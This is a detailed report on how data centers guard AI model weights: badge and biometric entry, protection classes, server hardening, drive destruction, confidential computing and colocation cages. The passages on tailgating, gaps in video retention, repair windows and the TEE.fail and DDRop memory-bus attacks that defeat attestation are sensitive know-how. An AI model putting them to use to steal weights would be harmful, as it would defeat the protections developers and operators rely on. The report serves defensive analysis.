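Some of the violence of 2026 was aimed at people. In April someone fired 13 shots at an Indiana city councilmember's front door and left a note reading "No Data Centers", according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026). Days later a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and tried to break into the company's headquarters with kerosene. In California, sheriff's deputies arrested a man for allegedly threatening a data center developer online.

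A data center's fence does not protect employees at home. None of these attackers is known to have wanted access to a server, but a thief who did could threaten an employee who has a badge instead of climbing the fence.

### Uptime and secrecy

The attacks on buildings and power equipment, and the Virginia plot, all threatened uptime. The published accounts contain no mention of an attempt to steal data or model weights. That is weak evidence that nobody tries to steal them, because a successful theft, unlike an explosion, may leave no trace. With no reported theft attempts, the public record provides almost no evidence of how well a boundary works against a thief. A careful thief would also have good reason to avoid the fence and come through the gate with a valid badge.

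An attack meant to knock a data center offline can also put its secrets at risk. A site's physical defenses depend on intact walls, working power and guards at their posts, and a strike can remove all three at once. Amazon's *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* says that the company put the safety of its personnel first, as it should, but an evacuated building is easier to enter. Firefighters and repair crews also have to be let in, perhaps in a hurry.

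A developer whose model weights were stored in a damaged hall would want to know whether the operator had recovered or destroyed every drive, even if the drives were encrypted. AWS's September updates, as quoted in the news reports, cover restoring data and replacing equipment but don't address this.

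## Entry to the building by access request, badge and biometric check

Whether a thief can get in through the gate depends on who can get a badge and what else people have to show at the door. Of the three hyperscalers, Microsoft publishes the most detailed account of its entry process.

### A technician's visit to a Microsoft site

A technician who has to replace a failed cooling fan in a Microsoft data center must first request access. Microsoft tracks requests for temporary and permanent access in a ticketing system, and its Datacenter Management team has to approve them. The technician needs a business reason, and the approval gives her only the access the job requires. The approval expires, and Microsoft renews it only if she still needs access.

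Staff check her identification before they issue her a badge or activate one she already has. Security officers staff the building entrance, and to go farther she must pass two-factor authentication, which requires two different kinds of proof that she may enter. One is a biometric check, in which a reader compares a physical feature, such as an iris or a fingerprint, with a stored record. Microsoft does not say which feature it uses. The other is presumably her badge, since Microsoft names badges and biometrics as its main methods of access.

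She can now enter the approved zones until her approval expires. If the fan is in an area Microsoft designates as "highly sensitive", she has to pass two-factor authentication again. Microsoft doesn't list these areas. The server floor also has metal detection on the way in and out. Everyone passes a final security checkpoint before leaving the building, and the access system logs entries and exits.

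Some doors and racks have ordinary locks. The technician can check out a key only if her badge carries the right access level, and she can't take the key off site. Staff audit the keys daily. Microsoft can cancel a lost badge immediately, but if she loses a key, it may have to change the lock on a single rack or door or, in the worst case, every lock in the facility.

### Visitors and their escorts

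A visitor to the same site must sign a non-disclosure agreement and get approval from the data center's management before the visit. On arrival, staff check the visitor's government-issued ID or Microsoft badge and hand over a sticky badge marked "Escort Only". This badge has no access levels, so it opens no doors. A Microsoft employee or an approved substitute stays with the visitor throughout, and a supervisor in the control room also watches by camera. If the visitor leaves with the badge, it expires within 24 hours.

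Staff also remove access levels from returned visitor badges before reusing them, so some temporary badges evidently do open doors. These probably go to people who have a short job on site and need no escort. Security officers count the stock of temporary badges at the start and end of every shift.

The safety of an escorted visit depends mainly on the escort's attention. Microsoft mentions tour groups but doesn't give a maximum number of visitors per escort. An escort can watch what a single repair engineer does with his hands, but watching ten guests that closely is much harder.

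AWS also checks visitors' identification, signs them in and has authorized staff escort them. Its own employees go through the same process if they have no continuing need to be at a data center. Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, a contract with its cloud customers, requires temporary visitors to get advance approval for the specific data center and the internal areas they want to see. They must also sign in and refer to an approved access record, but the contract doesn't mention escorts.

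### How Google and AWS control entry

Google requires both the applicant's manager and the data center's director to approve regular access. The access system limits people to zones that match their jobs and records when they use their cards at the perimeter doors, the loading area and other critical points. It also logs failed attempts, which Google investigates "as appropriate". According to Google's website, people entering the building pass several checkpoints with ID badges and iris scans.

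The contract is better evidence than the website because customers can hold Google to it. It allows Google to change the measures, but not in a way that materially reduces security. However, it requires only "dual authentication" and does not mention iris scans or any other biometric check. Google could presumably replace the iris scanners with PIN pads without breaching the contract.

At AWS, applicants for access must name the layer of the data center they need to enter, and approval is for a limited time. The reviewers include an area access manager, who also periodically checks whether employees on the staff list still need access. The server rooms are in what AWS calls the Data Layer, which has its own authorization procedure. Staff pass two-factor authentication at least twice before they reach the server floor.

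AWS's pages differ on whether vendors apply for access themselves or an approved AWS employee has to apply for them. Requiring an employee to apply is safer because someone inside the company has to vouch for the vendor.

| | Microsoft | Google | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Immediately when someone leaves or transfers | Not stated | Automatically when an employee's HR record ends; also when the approved period expires or the work is done |
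| Review of access lists | Every quarter | Not stated | "Routinely"; interval not stated |
| Retention of entry logs | Kept; period not stated | Kept; period not stated | Kept; period not stated |
| Retention of video | At least 90 days, unless local law differs | Up to 30 days | As law and compliance rules require; period not stated |
| Biometrics | Required to go beyond the entrance; type not stated | Iris scans, according to the website; not mentioned in the contract | Used at the perimeter and building entrances; type not stated |

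Google surely cancels the badges of people who leave, despite the gaps in its column, and outside auditors test access lists at all three companies. But a customer who has only the public documents can't tell how quickly Google cancels those badges.

Microsoft keeps video for at least 90 days and Google for at most 30, so the difference is at least 60 days. Suppose a company reviews its access records every three months and finds that someone misused a badge at a random point in the quarter. The footage would almost certainly still exist if it were kept for 90 days, but would be gone in about two cases out of three if it were kept for 30. Google writes that organizations can take months or years to discover a breach. It has other systems meant to catch tampering with servers in real time, and it can presumably save footage once it suspects something. Neither helps with a theft that nobody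 has noticed, so a month of video is very little for a building that holds model weights.

### What each check proves

A badge proves only that someone has a valid card, so a thief who found it in the parking lot would pass the same check as its owner. A PIN adds proof that the person knows a code, but the owner can share that code and a bystander can watch it being entered.

A biometric check provides evidence of identity. When an employee enrolls, the system converts a scan of the iris or fingerprint into a numerical template. At the door, it compares a new scan with the template and accepts the person if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but rejects more employees, so the operator has to balance the two kinds of error.

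A badge makes the biometric check more reliable because the system compares the person with only the badge owner's template. Suppose, for illustration, that a stranger's iris has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching any given template and that 500 people are enrolled. A stranger with a stolen badge would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the check. Without a badge, the system would compare the stranger with all 500 templates, and the chance would be about 1 in 200. The advantage of checking against one template grows with the number of people enrolled.

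A second door with the same check adds little against a thief who has copied an employee's badge and learned the PIN. A second door helps more if it requires a different authentication factor or if far fewer people have permission to use it. AWS doesn't say whether its two checks use different factors, but it approves access to each layer separately, so fewer people have permission to use the second door.

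None of these factors shows how many people went through the door. An employee can pass every check and then hold the door for a stranger, or fail to notice one who follows closely behind. An access control vestibule, or mantrap, is meant to prevent this "tailgating". It is a small space between two doors that can't both be open at once. After someone enters, the first door locks behind them, and the second opens once a sensor, camera or guard confirms that they are alone. If the biometric reader is inside the vestibule, a person who fails the check is still outside the secure area.

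Vijayan reported in *Google Offers Rare Glimpse at Its Data Center Security Measures* (2016) that Google had "circle-lock portals" to stop tailgaters. Google's current list of security layers doesn't mention them. AWS requires each person to authenticate at the server room door and has alarms meant to detect anyone who enters without doing so. These may catch tailgaters, but only after they are inside. Microsoft's account of entry mentions neither portals nor vestibules. Microsoft's doors have alarms that report every opening and any door left open too long, and the control room gets live video when an alarm goes off. This should reveal a propped door, but two people walking through together may look like a normal opening unless someone is watching the video.

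AWS also makes people badge out of its server rooms. Guards can use the log of exits to see who is still inside, and an exit without a matching entry suggests that the person followed someone else in.

A vestibule protects only the door it is on. A rack of servers won't fit through a one-person portal, so the loading area needs a different kind of door. People must also be able to leave quickly in a fire. Google puts alarms on its fire doors, and AWS's server room doors sound an alarm if someone opens them to leave in an emergency. A draft standard for the most sensitive AI facilities would make vestibules mandatory.

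### Zones and protection classes

The European standard for data center security, *EN 50600-2-5:2021* (2021), assigns each space one of four Protection Classes against unauthorized access, which gives engineers a formal way to describe a building that becomes harder to enter toward the middle. Its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 22237-6, *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures — Part 6* (2024), has almost the same scope and also uses Protection Classes. The European classes work as follows.

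| Class | Who may be there | Boundary at a fenced site | Boundary at a site without a fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public or semi-public area | The fence | The building's outer wall |
| 2 | All authorized people, including visitors | The building's outer wall and entrances | The barrier between the entrance and the data center's own areas |
| 3 | Specified employees and tenants; anyone else needs an authorized companion | The barrier between the entrance and the data center's own areas | An inner barrier within the data center |
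| 4 | Specified employees and tenants with an identified need; anyone else needs an authorized companion | A further barrier inside the Class 3 area | A further barrier inside the Class 3 area |

The classes apply to spaces, not to whole data centers, so a company that advertised a "Class 4 data center" would be misusing the standard. The last column also shows that a city building with no fence has to use its outer wall instead, which moves all the remaining boundaries indoors.

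*EN 50600-2-5:2021* requires the operator to decide, area by area, which spaces each person may enter alone. Permission to enter one space does not extend to others of the same or a lower class, so an engineer who may enter a Class 4 server room has no automatic right to enter a Class 3 generator room. AWS likewise requires a specific need for access to each layer.

The standard also requires every part of a boundary to resist unauthorized access equally well, so a thin partition wall around a door with an iris scanner would not comply. Cable ducts and other pathways between areas must not let people through. The standard recommends managing an access control system from an area at least as well protected as the one it controls. Otherwise an intruder could break into an ordinary office and give himself access to the server room.

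Outsiders can't easily check whether operators follow this recommendation. Microsoft's security operations center is in the main administration building and has its own access control, but Microsoft doesn't say whether that control is as strict as the server floor's. AWS's operations centers around the world can revoke access permissions remotely, so AWS can react quickly even if local staff are busy. But the security of a server room may then depend partly on an office in another country.

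The standard has a separate scale for the checks at each boundary. Level 1 is a mechanical key with a handwritten log, level 2 an electronic card, and level 3 a card with a second factor such as a PIN or a biometric. Level 4 adds measures that prevent tailgating. The three companies don't describe their sites in these terms, but their published controls fit the classes roughly as follows.

| Boundary | Microsoft | Google | AWS |
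|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Fence with a defined access point | Anti-climb fence | Staffed gate; fence at some sites |
| Class 2 | Entrance with security officers | Checkpoints, badge and iris scan | Entrance with security staff |
| Class 3 | Two factors, one of them biometric | Zones by job | Separate approval for the Infrastructure Layer |
| Class 4 | Second two-factor check for highly sensitive areas | Several factors at the server floor | Separate approval and several factors at the Data Layer |
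| Public evidence of level 4 checks | None | Circle-lock portals, reported in 2016 | Alarm if someone enters a server room without authenticating |

All three companies describe level 3 checks somewhere inside the building. The evidence for level 4 is much weaker, because Google's evidence is ten years old and AWS's alarm detects tailgating but may not prevent it. The rooms' classes are also uncertain, because under the standard they depend on the operator's own risk assessment, and none of these descriptions includes one.

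In rented buildings, the landlord and the tenant may both control the same entry route. Google operates its own biometric readers, cameras and metal detectors in other firms' data centers, independently of the landlord's. A corrupt employee of the landlord therefore can't admit someone to Google's area just by adding a name to the building's access list. AWS also rents many of its sites, but it doesn't say on its data center controls pages who runs the readers there.

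### Why approval matters more than the door

Even when they work perfectly, badge and biometric checks admit everyone on the access list. If a manager approves a spy as a maintenance contractor, the spy has a genuine badge and a matching iris, and goes through the vestibule alone. One of Microsoft's descriptions of its security layers rightly puts access approval first, ahead of the perimeter.

Every unnecessary name on the access list adds to the risk that someone on it will be willing to help a thief. In 2016, according to Vijayan, less than 1 percent of Google's more than 60,000 employees, or roughly 600 people at most, had permission to enter any of its data centers. If each of 600 people independently had a 0.1 percent chance of being willing to help a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one was willing would be 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 percent. With 100 people it would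 be about 10 percent. The 0.1 percent is invented, and Google's current number is probably different.

People stay on access lists too long mainly because nobody notices that they no longer need access. AWS links revocation to its HR system, so every employee who leaves should lose access. It revokes a contractor's access when the approved period expires or the necessary work is complete. If a contractor's employer fires him before then and doesn't tell AWS, he may keep his access for a while. Microsoft's quarterly review limits the same problem. If a permission becomes unnecessary at a random time and nothing else removes it, it will remain for about six and a half weeks on average, and three months at most.

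That may be acceptable when the danger is vandalism or a stolen disk. But a single visit could be enough to steal model weights, so deciding carefully whether to grant access matters more than revoking it promptly.

Separating duties makes it harder for one dishonest employee to abuse the process. Google requires approval from both a manager and a director, which helps if the director doesn't simply trust the manager. AWS has separate teams run its access control and access monitoring systems, so a person who adds an accomplice to an access list should not also be able to hide the visit. It is unclear whether this separation covers doors as well as computer systems. AWS claims that its checks ensure "no security event could go undetected", but no operator can know this, because an undetected event would be missing from its records. Microsoft gives physical and logical operations to different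 teams, so a technician who can touch a server doesn't necessarily have an account on it.

AI developers that rent their computing power don't control these lists, but operators can tighten them for particular customers. Only employees whose US citizenship AWS has confirmed may enter the data centers of GovCloud, its cloud for American government work. Citizenship is weak evidence of trustworthiness, but an AI developer with enough bargaining power could ask for a shorter list or stricter background checks at the sites that hold its weights.

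Google also plans for failures in the approval process. Some of its threat scenarios assume that the attacker already has legitimate access to the server floor, so only the protections on the racks and machines can stop the theft.

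## The server floor, its hardware and its discarded disks

A technician with an approved job can get within arm's reach of a server without breaking any rules. What she could take from it depends on how closely the operator watches her and whether the data is encrypted at that moment. Encryption protects a stored disk well but a running machine much less well, as researchers showed several times in 2025 and 2026 with equipment that cost under $1,000.

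### Screening people and watching the racks

Microsoft screens people's whole bodies for metal when they enter and leave the server floor. Only approved devices are allowed on the floor, and cameras monitor the front and back of every rack. Security officers check that anyone bringing equipment in or out follows procedure.

The exit screening should catch someone carrying a disk drive. Microsoft doesn't publish how small an object its detectors can find, and no metal detector can stop a copy that leaves over the network. A hall with 1,000 racks has 2,000 rack faces to watch, far more than guards can follow live, so most camera footage becomes useful only once someone has a reason to look at it. Even then, it may show that a technician opened a server but not what she did inside.

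AWS claims that breached servers shut down automatically, which, if it works, would cover some of what cameras miss. Google lists laser-based intrusion detection among its server-floor protections but doesn't explain where it uses the lasers. Such systems usually raise an alarm when something interrupts or reflects a beam, so they can detect a person in an aisle that should be empty but can't distinguish an honest technician from a dishonest one.

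### Google's "physical-to-logical space"

Google has published the fullest account of how to defend against an attacker who already has legitimate access to the server floor. It calls the area left to defend the "physical-to-logical space", which runs from arm's length of a machine in a rack to the machine's runtime environment, where its programs run. Google compares a server to a phone, which most people hand only to someone with a good reason to hold it, even when it is locked.

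The first defense is hardware hardening, which minimizes what a person at the rack can access. In a conventional company data center, the racks are open and the servers have exposed ports, so anyone on the floor can reach removable storage or plug in a USB stick with malware. Google removes or disables exposed ports and locks the remaining ones in firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. It monitors storage devices for tampering and encrypts their contents. Where the hardware allows, it also authenticates new devices before they can join the running system. In "certain scenarios" Google puts the whole rack in a secure enclosure with alarms, so that no staff can reach the machines.

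Google then looks for signs that someone has got past the hardening. Software on the servers and on small management computers inside them reports login attempts, newly inserted devices and alarms from tamper sensors. A single signal may be a fault, so Google combines them. For example, a rack door alarm together with a signal that someone has opened a server's case might count as a high-risk event. After such an event, the exposed programs can wipe sensitive data and shut down sensitive services, the network can cut off the rack, and Google can move the work to other machines or another data center.

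This design suits model weights better than a camera does, because it can act before a guard has left the control room. A developer also loses little by wiping one copy if other copies exist. But Google offers no test results to support its broad claim that an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data". It also doesn't say how many racks have enclosures, or whether those racks include the machines that run AI models.

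Repairs are the hardest case because a technician who replaces a memory module has to open the rack and the server's case, which produces the same two signals as Google's example of an attack. Google must have a way to tell planned repairs from attacks, presumably by matching alarms to work orders, but a dishonest technician with a real work order would pass that check. An operator could protect the server's data by moving all work off the machine and wiping it before anyone opens it, but this wouldn't reveal a device that the technician left inside.

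### What a stolen disk or altered server is worth

Google puts Titan, a security chip it designed, on its servers so that other systems can check that a machine is genuine. Google also uses verified boot, in which each piece of startup software checks the digital signature of the next before running it. Only machines that run the intended software and firmware can obtain credentials for Google's production network, and Google can revoke a machine's identity centrally. If a thief installs altered firmware or connects his own server, that machine should therefore be unable to communicate with the rest of the data center.

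Encrypting stored data, known as encryption at rest, makes a stolen disk similarly useless without the key. Google manages the keys through a central service, so a thief who pulls a disk from a rack also has to attack Google's software or find an accomplice with access to the key. Google can require a second engineer's approval for sensitive operations, so one accomplice may not be enough.

Data moving between machines is protected less uniformly. AWS automatically encrypts all data on the network between its data centers before it leaves a secured facility. Google encrypts traffic between workloads in its cloud infrastructure, but it exempts some high-performance workloads if their traffic stays within the data center's physical security layers. Google doesn't name those workloads, but large AI models are obvious candidates because they run on many chips that constantly exchange data. Exempt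 traffic relies on the data center's physical security instead of this encryption.

### From asset tag to shredder

Drives fail routinely in a large fleet, so many leave the floor for ordinary reasons. Suppose an operator has a million drives and replaces 5 percent of them a year. If it lost track of only one in 10,000 of the discarded drives, it would lose five a year.

According to a Google employee's account, *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020), Google gives every drive a barcode and an asset tag, which staff scan to track its location and status from purchase to destruction. A drive that fails a performance test leaves the inventory and goes to the disk erase room, the sixth of Google's security layers. There a multi-step process wipes the drive, replacing every bit with a zero. If the drive can't be erased, staff keep it in secure storage until they can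 destroy it.

According to Google's later description, an encrypted drive must also pass two independent verifications before it may leave the company's custody. If a drive doesn't pass, Google shreds it on site. AWS classifies storage devices that have held customer data as "Critical" throughout their lives and keeps them under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. It follows NIST 800-88, a US government guide to erasing storage media whose methods range from overwriting to physical destruction, but doesn't say which methods it uses on which drives.

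Overwriting erases data well on magnetic disks, but flash drives have spare memory cells that ordinary write commands don't reach, so some old data can survive. Encryption solves most of this problem, because destroying the key makes any leftover data unreadable.

A drive also has to pass through the building's exits. Wong went through a circle lock, so Google was still using them in 2020. Shipments go through a loading dock that is physically isolated from the rest of the data center. Trucks need approval to enter the dock, and a guard must be present whenever a shipment arrives or leaves.

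If an operator follows these procedures, its discarded drives are a poor target, much worse than a running server. A thief would have to get the right drive before it was shredded, and the encryption keys should still be out of his reach.

### Why data in use is harder to protect

Ordinary processors can't calculate directly with encrypted numbers, and the methods that get around this are far too slow for large AI models. A machine that runs a model therefore has to decrypt the weights and keep them in memory for as long as the model is in service, which can be months. Help Net Security's *This supercomputer encrypts your data even while it's running it* (2026) calls this period the "third moment", which encrypting stored and moving data doesn't protect.

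Confidential computing is meant to close the gap. The hardware sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that other software on the machine can't read. Even the cloud provider's administrators shouldn't be able to read it. Current server processors also encrypt the TEE's data before sending it to the memory modules. Intel sells two versions, SGX for parts of programs and TDX for whole virtual machines (software-defined computers that share one physical server). AMD's version for virtual machines is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extends the protection to its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run many of the largest AI models.

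Remote attestation lets a distant customer check that the protection is switched on. The processor signs a report on its own state with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains how a developer can use this to protect a model. The developer's decryption key goes to the machine only after a verification service has checked reports from both the GPU and the ordinary processor (CPU) beside it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the weights then stay protected on the CPU, in GPU memory and on the links between chips.

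The slowdown is often modest. NVIDIA, the vendor, claims up to 98 percent of normal performance, which is a best-case figure. On a supercomputer at the University of Cologne, researchers measured slowdowns of 4.4 percent for a genomics job that mainly used the disks and 18 percent for one that mainly used memory.

Help Net Security wrote of the Cologne machine that "a person with the keys to the building still cannot open the box." That may be true for an administrator at a keyboard, but it is much less certain for someone who can physically open the server.

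### The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers in four projects broke these protections with a small circuit board placed between the server's processor and its memory. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Date | Equipment cost | Memory | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | DDR4 | Memory protection in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
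| WireTap | About the same time | Under $1,000 | DDR4 | Attestation in SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Attestation in SGX and TDX, and through it NVIDIA's; secrecy of data in SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Under $200 | DDR5 | Memory protection in SGX, TDX and, to a lesser extent, SEV-SNP; attestation in TDX |

According to SecurityWeek, the team behind Battering RAM had already broken AMD's protection in 2024 with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded to that earlier attack with software fixes, but Battering RAM got around them. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work, takes this as evidence that the weakness lies in the hardware's design. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes another attack, WireTap, which extracted the key that SGX machines use to prove they are genuine.

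Both attacks worked only on the older memory. A few weeks later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines with newer DDR5 memory. They also recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, despite an extra feature meant to stop this kind of attack.

The underlying problem is that chipmakers compromised on encryption to protect more memory. An older version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel switched to a simpler method in which the same data at the same place in memory always looks the same after encryption. Someone who can watch the memory can therefore recognize repeated values and work out secrets from them. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hardware also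 can't confirm that encrypted data is the latest version, only that it is encrypted. Intel has indicated that an update can't change the encryption hardware in current processors, so these weaknesses will remain for the life of the servers.

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, a price hobbyists can afford. For model weights, price matters less than the equipment's size and speed, because a thief with the means to go after a leading model could have paid $170,000. The earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which made it easier to notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe a compact board that runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install.

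Besides the board, a thief using TEE.fail needs control of the server's operating system, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. DDRop also requires software control of the server, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. This is a good reason to give physical and software access to different teams, as Microsoft does, because a corrupt technician would then need a corrupt administrator or a hacker as a partner.

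The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside a laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, since KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace. The university also says an attacker could reach a server through data center maintenance staff or government surveillance.

### What this means for AI chips

TEE.fail defeated NVIDIA's check through the CPU. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. They then ran a chatbot interface and a programming tool without confidential computing protection, and the check still passed.

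An attacker could do this on a server at home. If he then got a developer's key service to deal with that server, and the service checked only that the hardware was genuine, it would give him the key to the weights without his ever going near the data center. A developer therefore has to check where a machine is, or at least who runs it, as well as what kind of machine it is.

None of the published accounts describes reading weights directly from a GPU's memory. In the accelerators that run the largest models, this memory sits in the same package as the processor, leaving no slot for a board like those in the table, which probably makes a direct attack harder. But the key that decrypts the model goes to a protected virtual machine that uses the CPU's memory, which the four attacks expose. Outsiders also have trouble judging the GPU side. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study from IBM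 Research, describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### The chipmakers' reply

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results, but say that physical attacks fall outside their threat models, the lists of dangers a product is meant to withstand. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. Intel maintains its earlier position on such attacks in *TEE.fail* (2025). Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop in 2026.

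Intel did disclose this limit in 2021. It recommends an optional integrity check on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM, and advises customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust whoever runs the machine. Chuang and colleagues found several products that rely on this trust being unnecessary, including one that handles millions of dollars in cryptocurrency transactions a month.

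An AI developer that rents servers may want confidential computing because it can't inspect the provider's guards and badge readers, yet the chipmakers promise protection only if those guards and badge readers work. Although confidential computing can't make up for a badly guarded server floor, it is still worth having because it protects against hackers and dishonest administrators who never touch the machine.

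Chipmakers and researchers are trying to make the proof identify the machine's owner as well. Sakurai (2026) proposes in *TEE Anchor* that an organization sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors. A customer's software then compares the certificate with the processor's own report, a check that added only about 5 milliseconds in tests. AMD already has a signing key for registered cloud providers, and Intel has a certificate for platform owners, but each works only with its own company's chips. Sakurai's design covers both.

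These certificates would expose the attacker with a server at home, because his processor isn't on the list. They prove who manages a machine but not how well that organization guards it, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own servers. If a thief extracted the attestation key from one approved Intel server, he could probably forge that server's reports from anywhere until the owner revoked its certificate. The owner also has to revoke a server's certificate when selling or scrapping it, so operators need to track old processors as carefully as old disks. Their published accounts of disposal cover only storage.

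A data center that holds model weights is probably most vulnerable during the few minutes when someone has a server open. An operator could send two people to every repair and inspect the inside of the machine before returning it to service. Installing hardware in a memory slot normally requires switching the server off, so an unexplained shutdown is also worth investigating. None of the three hyperscalers' public descriptions mentions two-person repairs or such inspections. Someone could also tamper with a server before it reaches the loading dock, out of sight of the guards on the floor. Google designs its own server boards and vets its component suppliers partly for this reason, and a draft standard for the most sensitive AI facilities would require tamper-resistant accelerators.

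## Colocation cages, private suites and shared spaces

In a colocation data center, the operator runs the boundary, lobby, corridors, loading dock, power and cooling, though it may rent the building from someone else. Each tenant has its own enclosure inside, which can be anything from one locked cabinet to an entire hall. The technician who opens a tenant's server may work for the operator, and the people at the next row of racks may work for a competitor. How well an enclosure protects the servers depends as much on who can open its door as on its walls.

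### What the landlord controls

Equinix's contract for US state and local government and education customers grants a license rather than a lease, so the customer may use the space but has no property right in it. Equinix decides exactly where in the building the space is. If Equinix rents the building, the contract is subordinate to Equinix's own lease with the owner.

The tenant decides who may enter its space by keeping a list of authorized people in an online portal, which the landlord's guards and badge readers enforce. QTS, another large American colocation company, has a similar system. According to QTS's *Data Center Rules and Regulations*, everyone comes through a single entrance past a security desk, and only people the tenant has named can add someone to its list. QTS disables badges after 180 days without use. At Equinix, the limit is a year, according to its *Entering and Exiting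 an IBX* (IBX is its name for its data centers). A former employee who keeps coming back never reaches the limit, so the tenant has to remove people from the list as soon as they leave.

The landlord decides how strong the shared defenses are. Equinix's contract lists mantraps, biometric readers and video monitoring as examples, but leaves the choice of safeguards to the company's "sole discretion" and does not guarantee that the space is completely secure. Equinix's *Platform Security* gives more detail, stating that staff and visitors need at least two authentication factors to enter and that the company periodically runs unannounced intrusion tests at its sites. A fact sheet from Digital Realty, one of Equinix's largest competitors, lists round-the-clock guards, biometric and photo-badge access and 93 days of stored video at one California site. That is about three times as long as Google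 keeps its video, but the sheet is undated and covers only one site, so it is weak evidence of Digital Realty's current practice.

Under its contract, Equinix gives uptime priority over secrecy. The company promises to report most incidents that affect a tenant's service within 30 minutes of discovery, but allows itself 24 hours to report that someone has entered, or tried to enter, the tenant's cage without permission. Both deadlines can slip if circumstances require it. The tenant gets a bill credit if power, cooling or network connections fail for too long, but not for a security failure. Most customers would probably choose the same priorities, but if the cage holds model weights, a day's delay gives a thief plenty of time to make more copies of them.

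QTS requires all equipment to pass through its receiving department but takes no responsibility for shipments that go missing. Tenants must encrypt any data on the equipment they send. Encryption protects the data on a lost disk, but it does not prevent someone from tampering with a new server while it waits in the receiving area. A careful tenant would collect its shipments immediately and inspect them before installing them.

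### From locked cabinet to whole building

Tenants can choose among several kinds of enclosure. Whoever controls the lock normally also keeps the entry log, so the table combines the two.

| Enclosure | Typical construction | Who runs the lock and log | What neighbors can see | Cable routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked cabinet | Metal cabinet with perforated doors | Landlord, if the lock is electronic; a combination lock keeps no log in the landlord's system | Some of the equipment, from the aisle | Shared right up to the cabinet |
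| Mesh cage | Steel mesh on four sides; closure above and below varies | Landlord, unless the tenant arranges otherwise | Racks and people at work | Shared up to the cage, and sometimes above or below it |
| Private suite | Solid walls | Landlord or tenant | Little, except when the door is open | Shared outside the suite |
| Whole hall | The building's internal walls | Often the tenant | Deliveries and visitors in the corridor | Shared outside the hall |
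| Whole building | Outer walls, often with a fence | Depends on the lease | The outside of the building | Shared only outside the building |

Equinix's *Secure Cabinet Express* describes a lockable cabinet that is 79 inches high, with front and rear doors that are 80 percent perforated to let air through. The tenant can't replace its combination lock with another type. On other cabinets in shared areas, Equinix allows only its own card-and-PIN reader for access control. A locked cabinet stops a passerby from pulling out a server. But other tenants have good reasons to spend hours in the same aisle, so a tenant relies on the landlord's cameras and guards to detect anyone paying attention to a cabinet that isn't theirs.

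A cage keeps other tenants a little farther away. According to Equinix's *Private Cages*, some cages have hard walls, but most have steel mesh with 2-inch openings and wire 0.15 inches thick. The wire is slightly thicker than in the standard grade listed in MH-USA's *Data Center Security Cages & Server Room Enclosures*, a manufacturer's sales page. Its high-security grade has thicker wire and 1-inch openings. Mesh lets air through and keeps people away from the racks, but people outside can still see in, and someone inside could pass a small object to them.

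A cage may be open at the top. MH-USA's standard cage is 8 feet high, only 17 inches taller than Equinix's cabinet, but the company also sells cages that reach the structural ceiling or have a mesh roof. Equinix describes walls of "standard height" on all four sides and doesn't mention a roof. An open top keeps overhead cables accessible, but the tenant then relies on somebody noticing anyone who climbs over the wall.

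Many halls also have a raised floor, with space beneath it for cables and cold air, and a false ceiling with a similar gap above it. HPE's *Service Description* for its colocation customers lists one cage that runs from the raised floor to the false ceiling and another that runs from the concrete slab below to the slab above. Only the slab-to-slab cage closes both gaps. The raised-floor version is hard to reconcile with the European standard's rule that every part of a boundary should resist intruders equally well.

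The solid walls of a suite or hall hide what equipment a tenant has and when its staff come and go. Equinix has a policy of not revealing where a customer's cage is, and it bans photography unless one of its technicians is present. But a neighboring tenant can still recognize a row of liquid-cooled AI racks through a cage's mesh. A developer that keeps model weights in a shared building should rent a suite or hall if it can.

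The walls of a cage or suite don't protect the cables that leave it. A tenant's network leaves the enclosure at a handover point and continues through the landlord's cabling to other tenants or telecom companies. Equinix states that it doesn't monitor these connections. At QTS, tenants can enter the "meet-me room", where networks join, only if they rent space there and have an escort. Encryption stops someone who taps a cable from reading the traffic, but it doesn't stop them from cutting the cable. A tenant with two cages in the same building should encrypt traffic between them as it would between cities.

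### Keys, cameras and the landlord's technicians

By default, Equinix operates the lock on a tenant's cage. The tenant can order a two-person rule, which opens the door only if two authorized people present their credentials within a set time. This rule doesn't ensure that the second person stays and watches. The tenant can also order a reader inside the cage, which either only records people as they leave or must also unlock the door to let them out.

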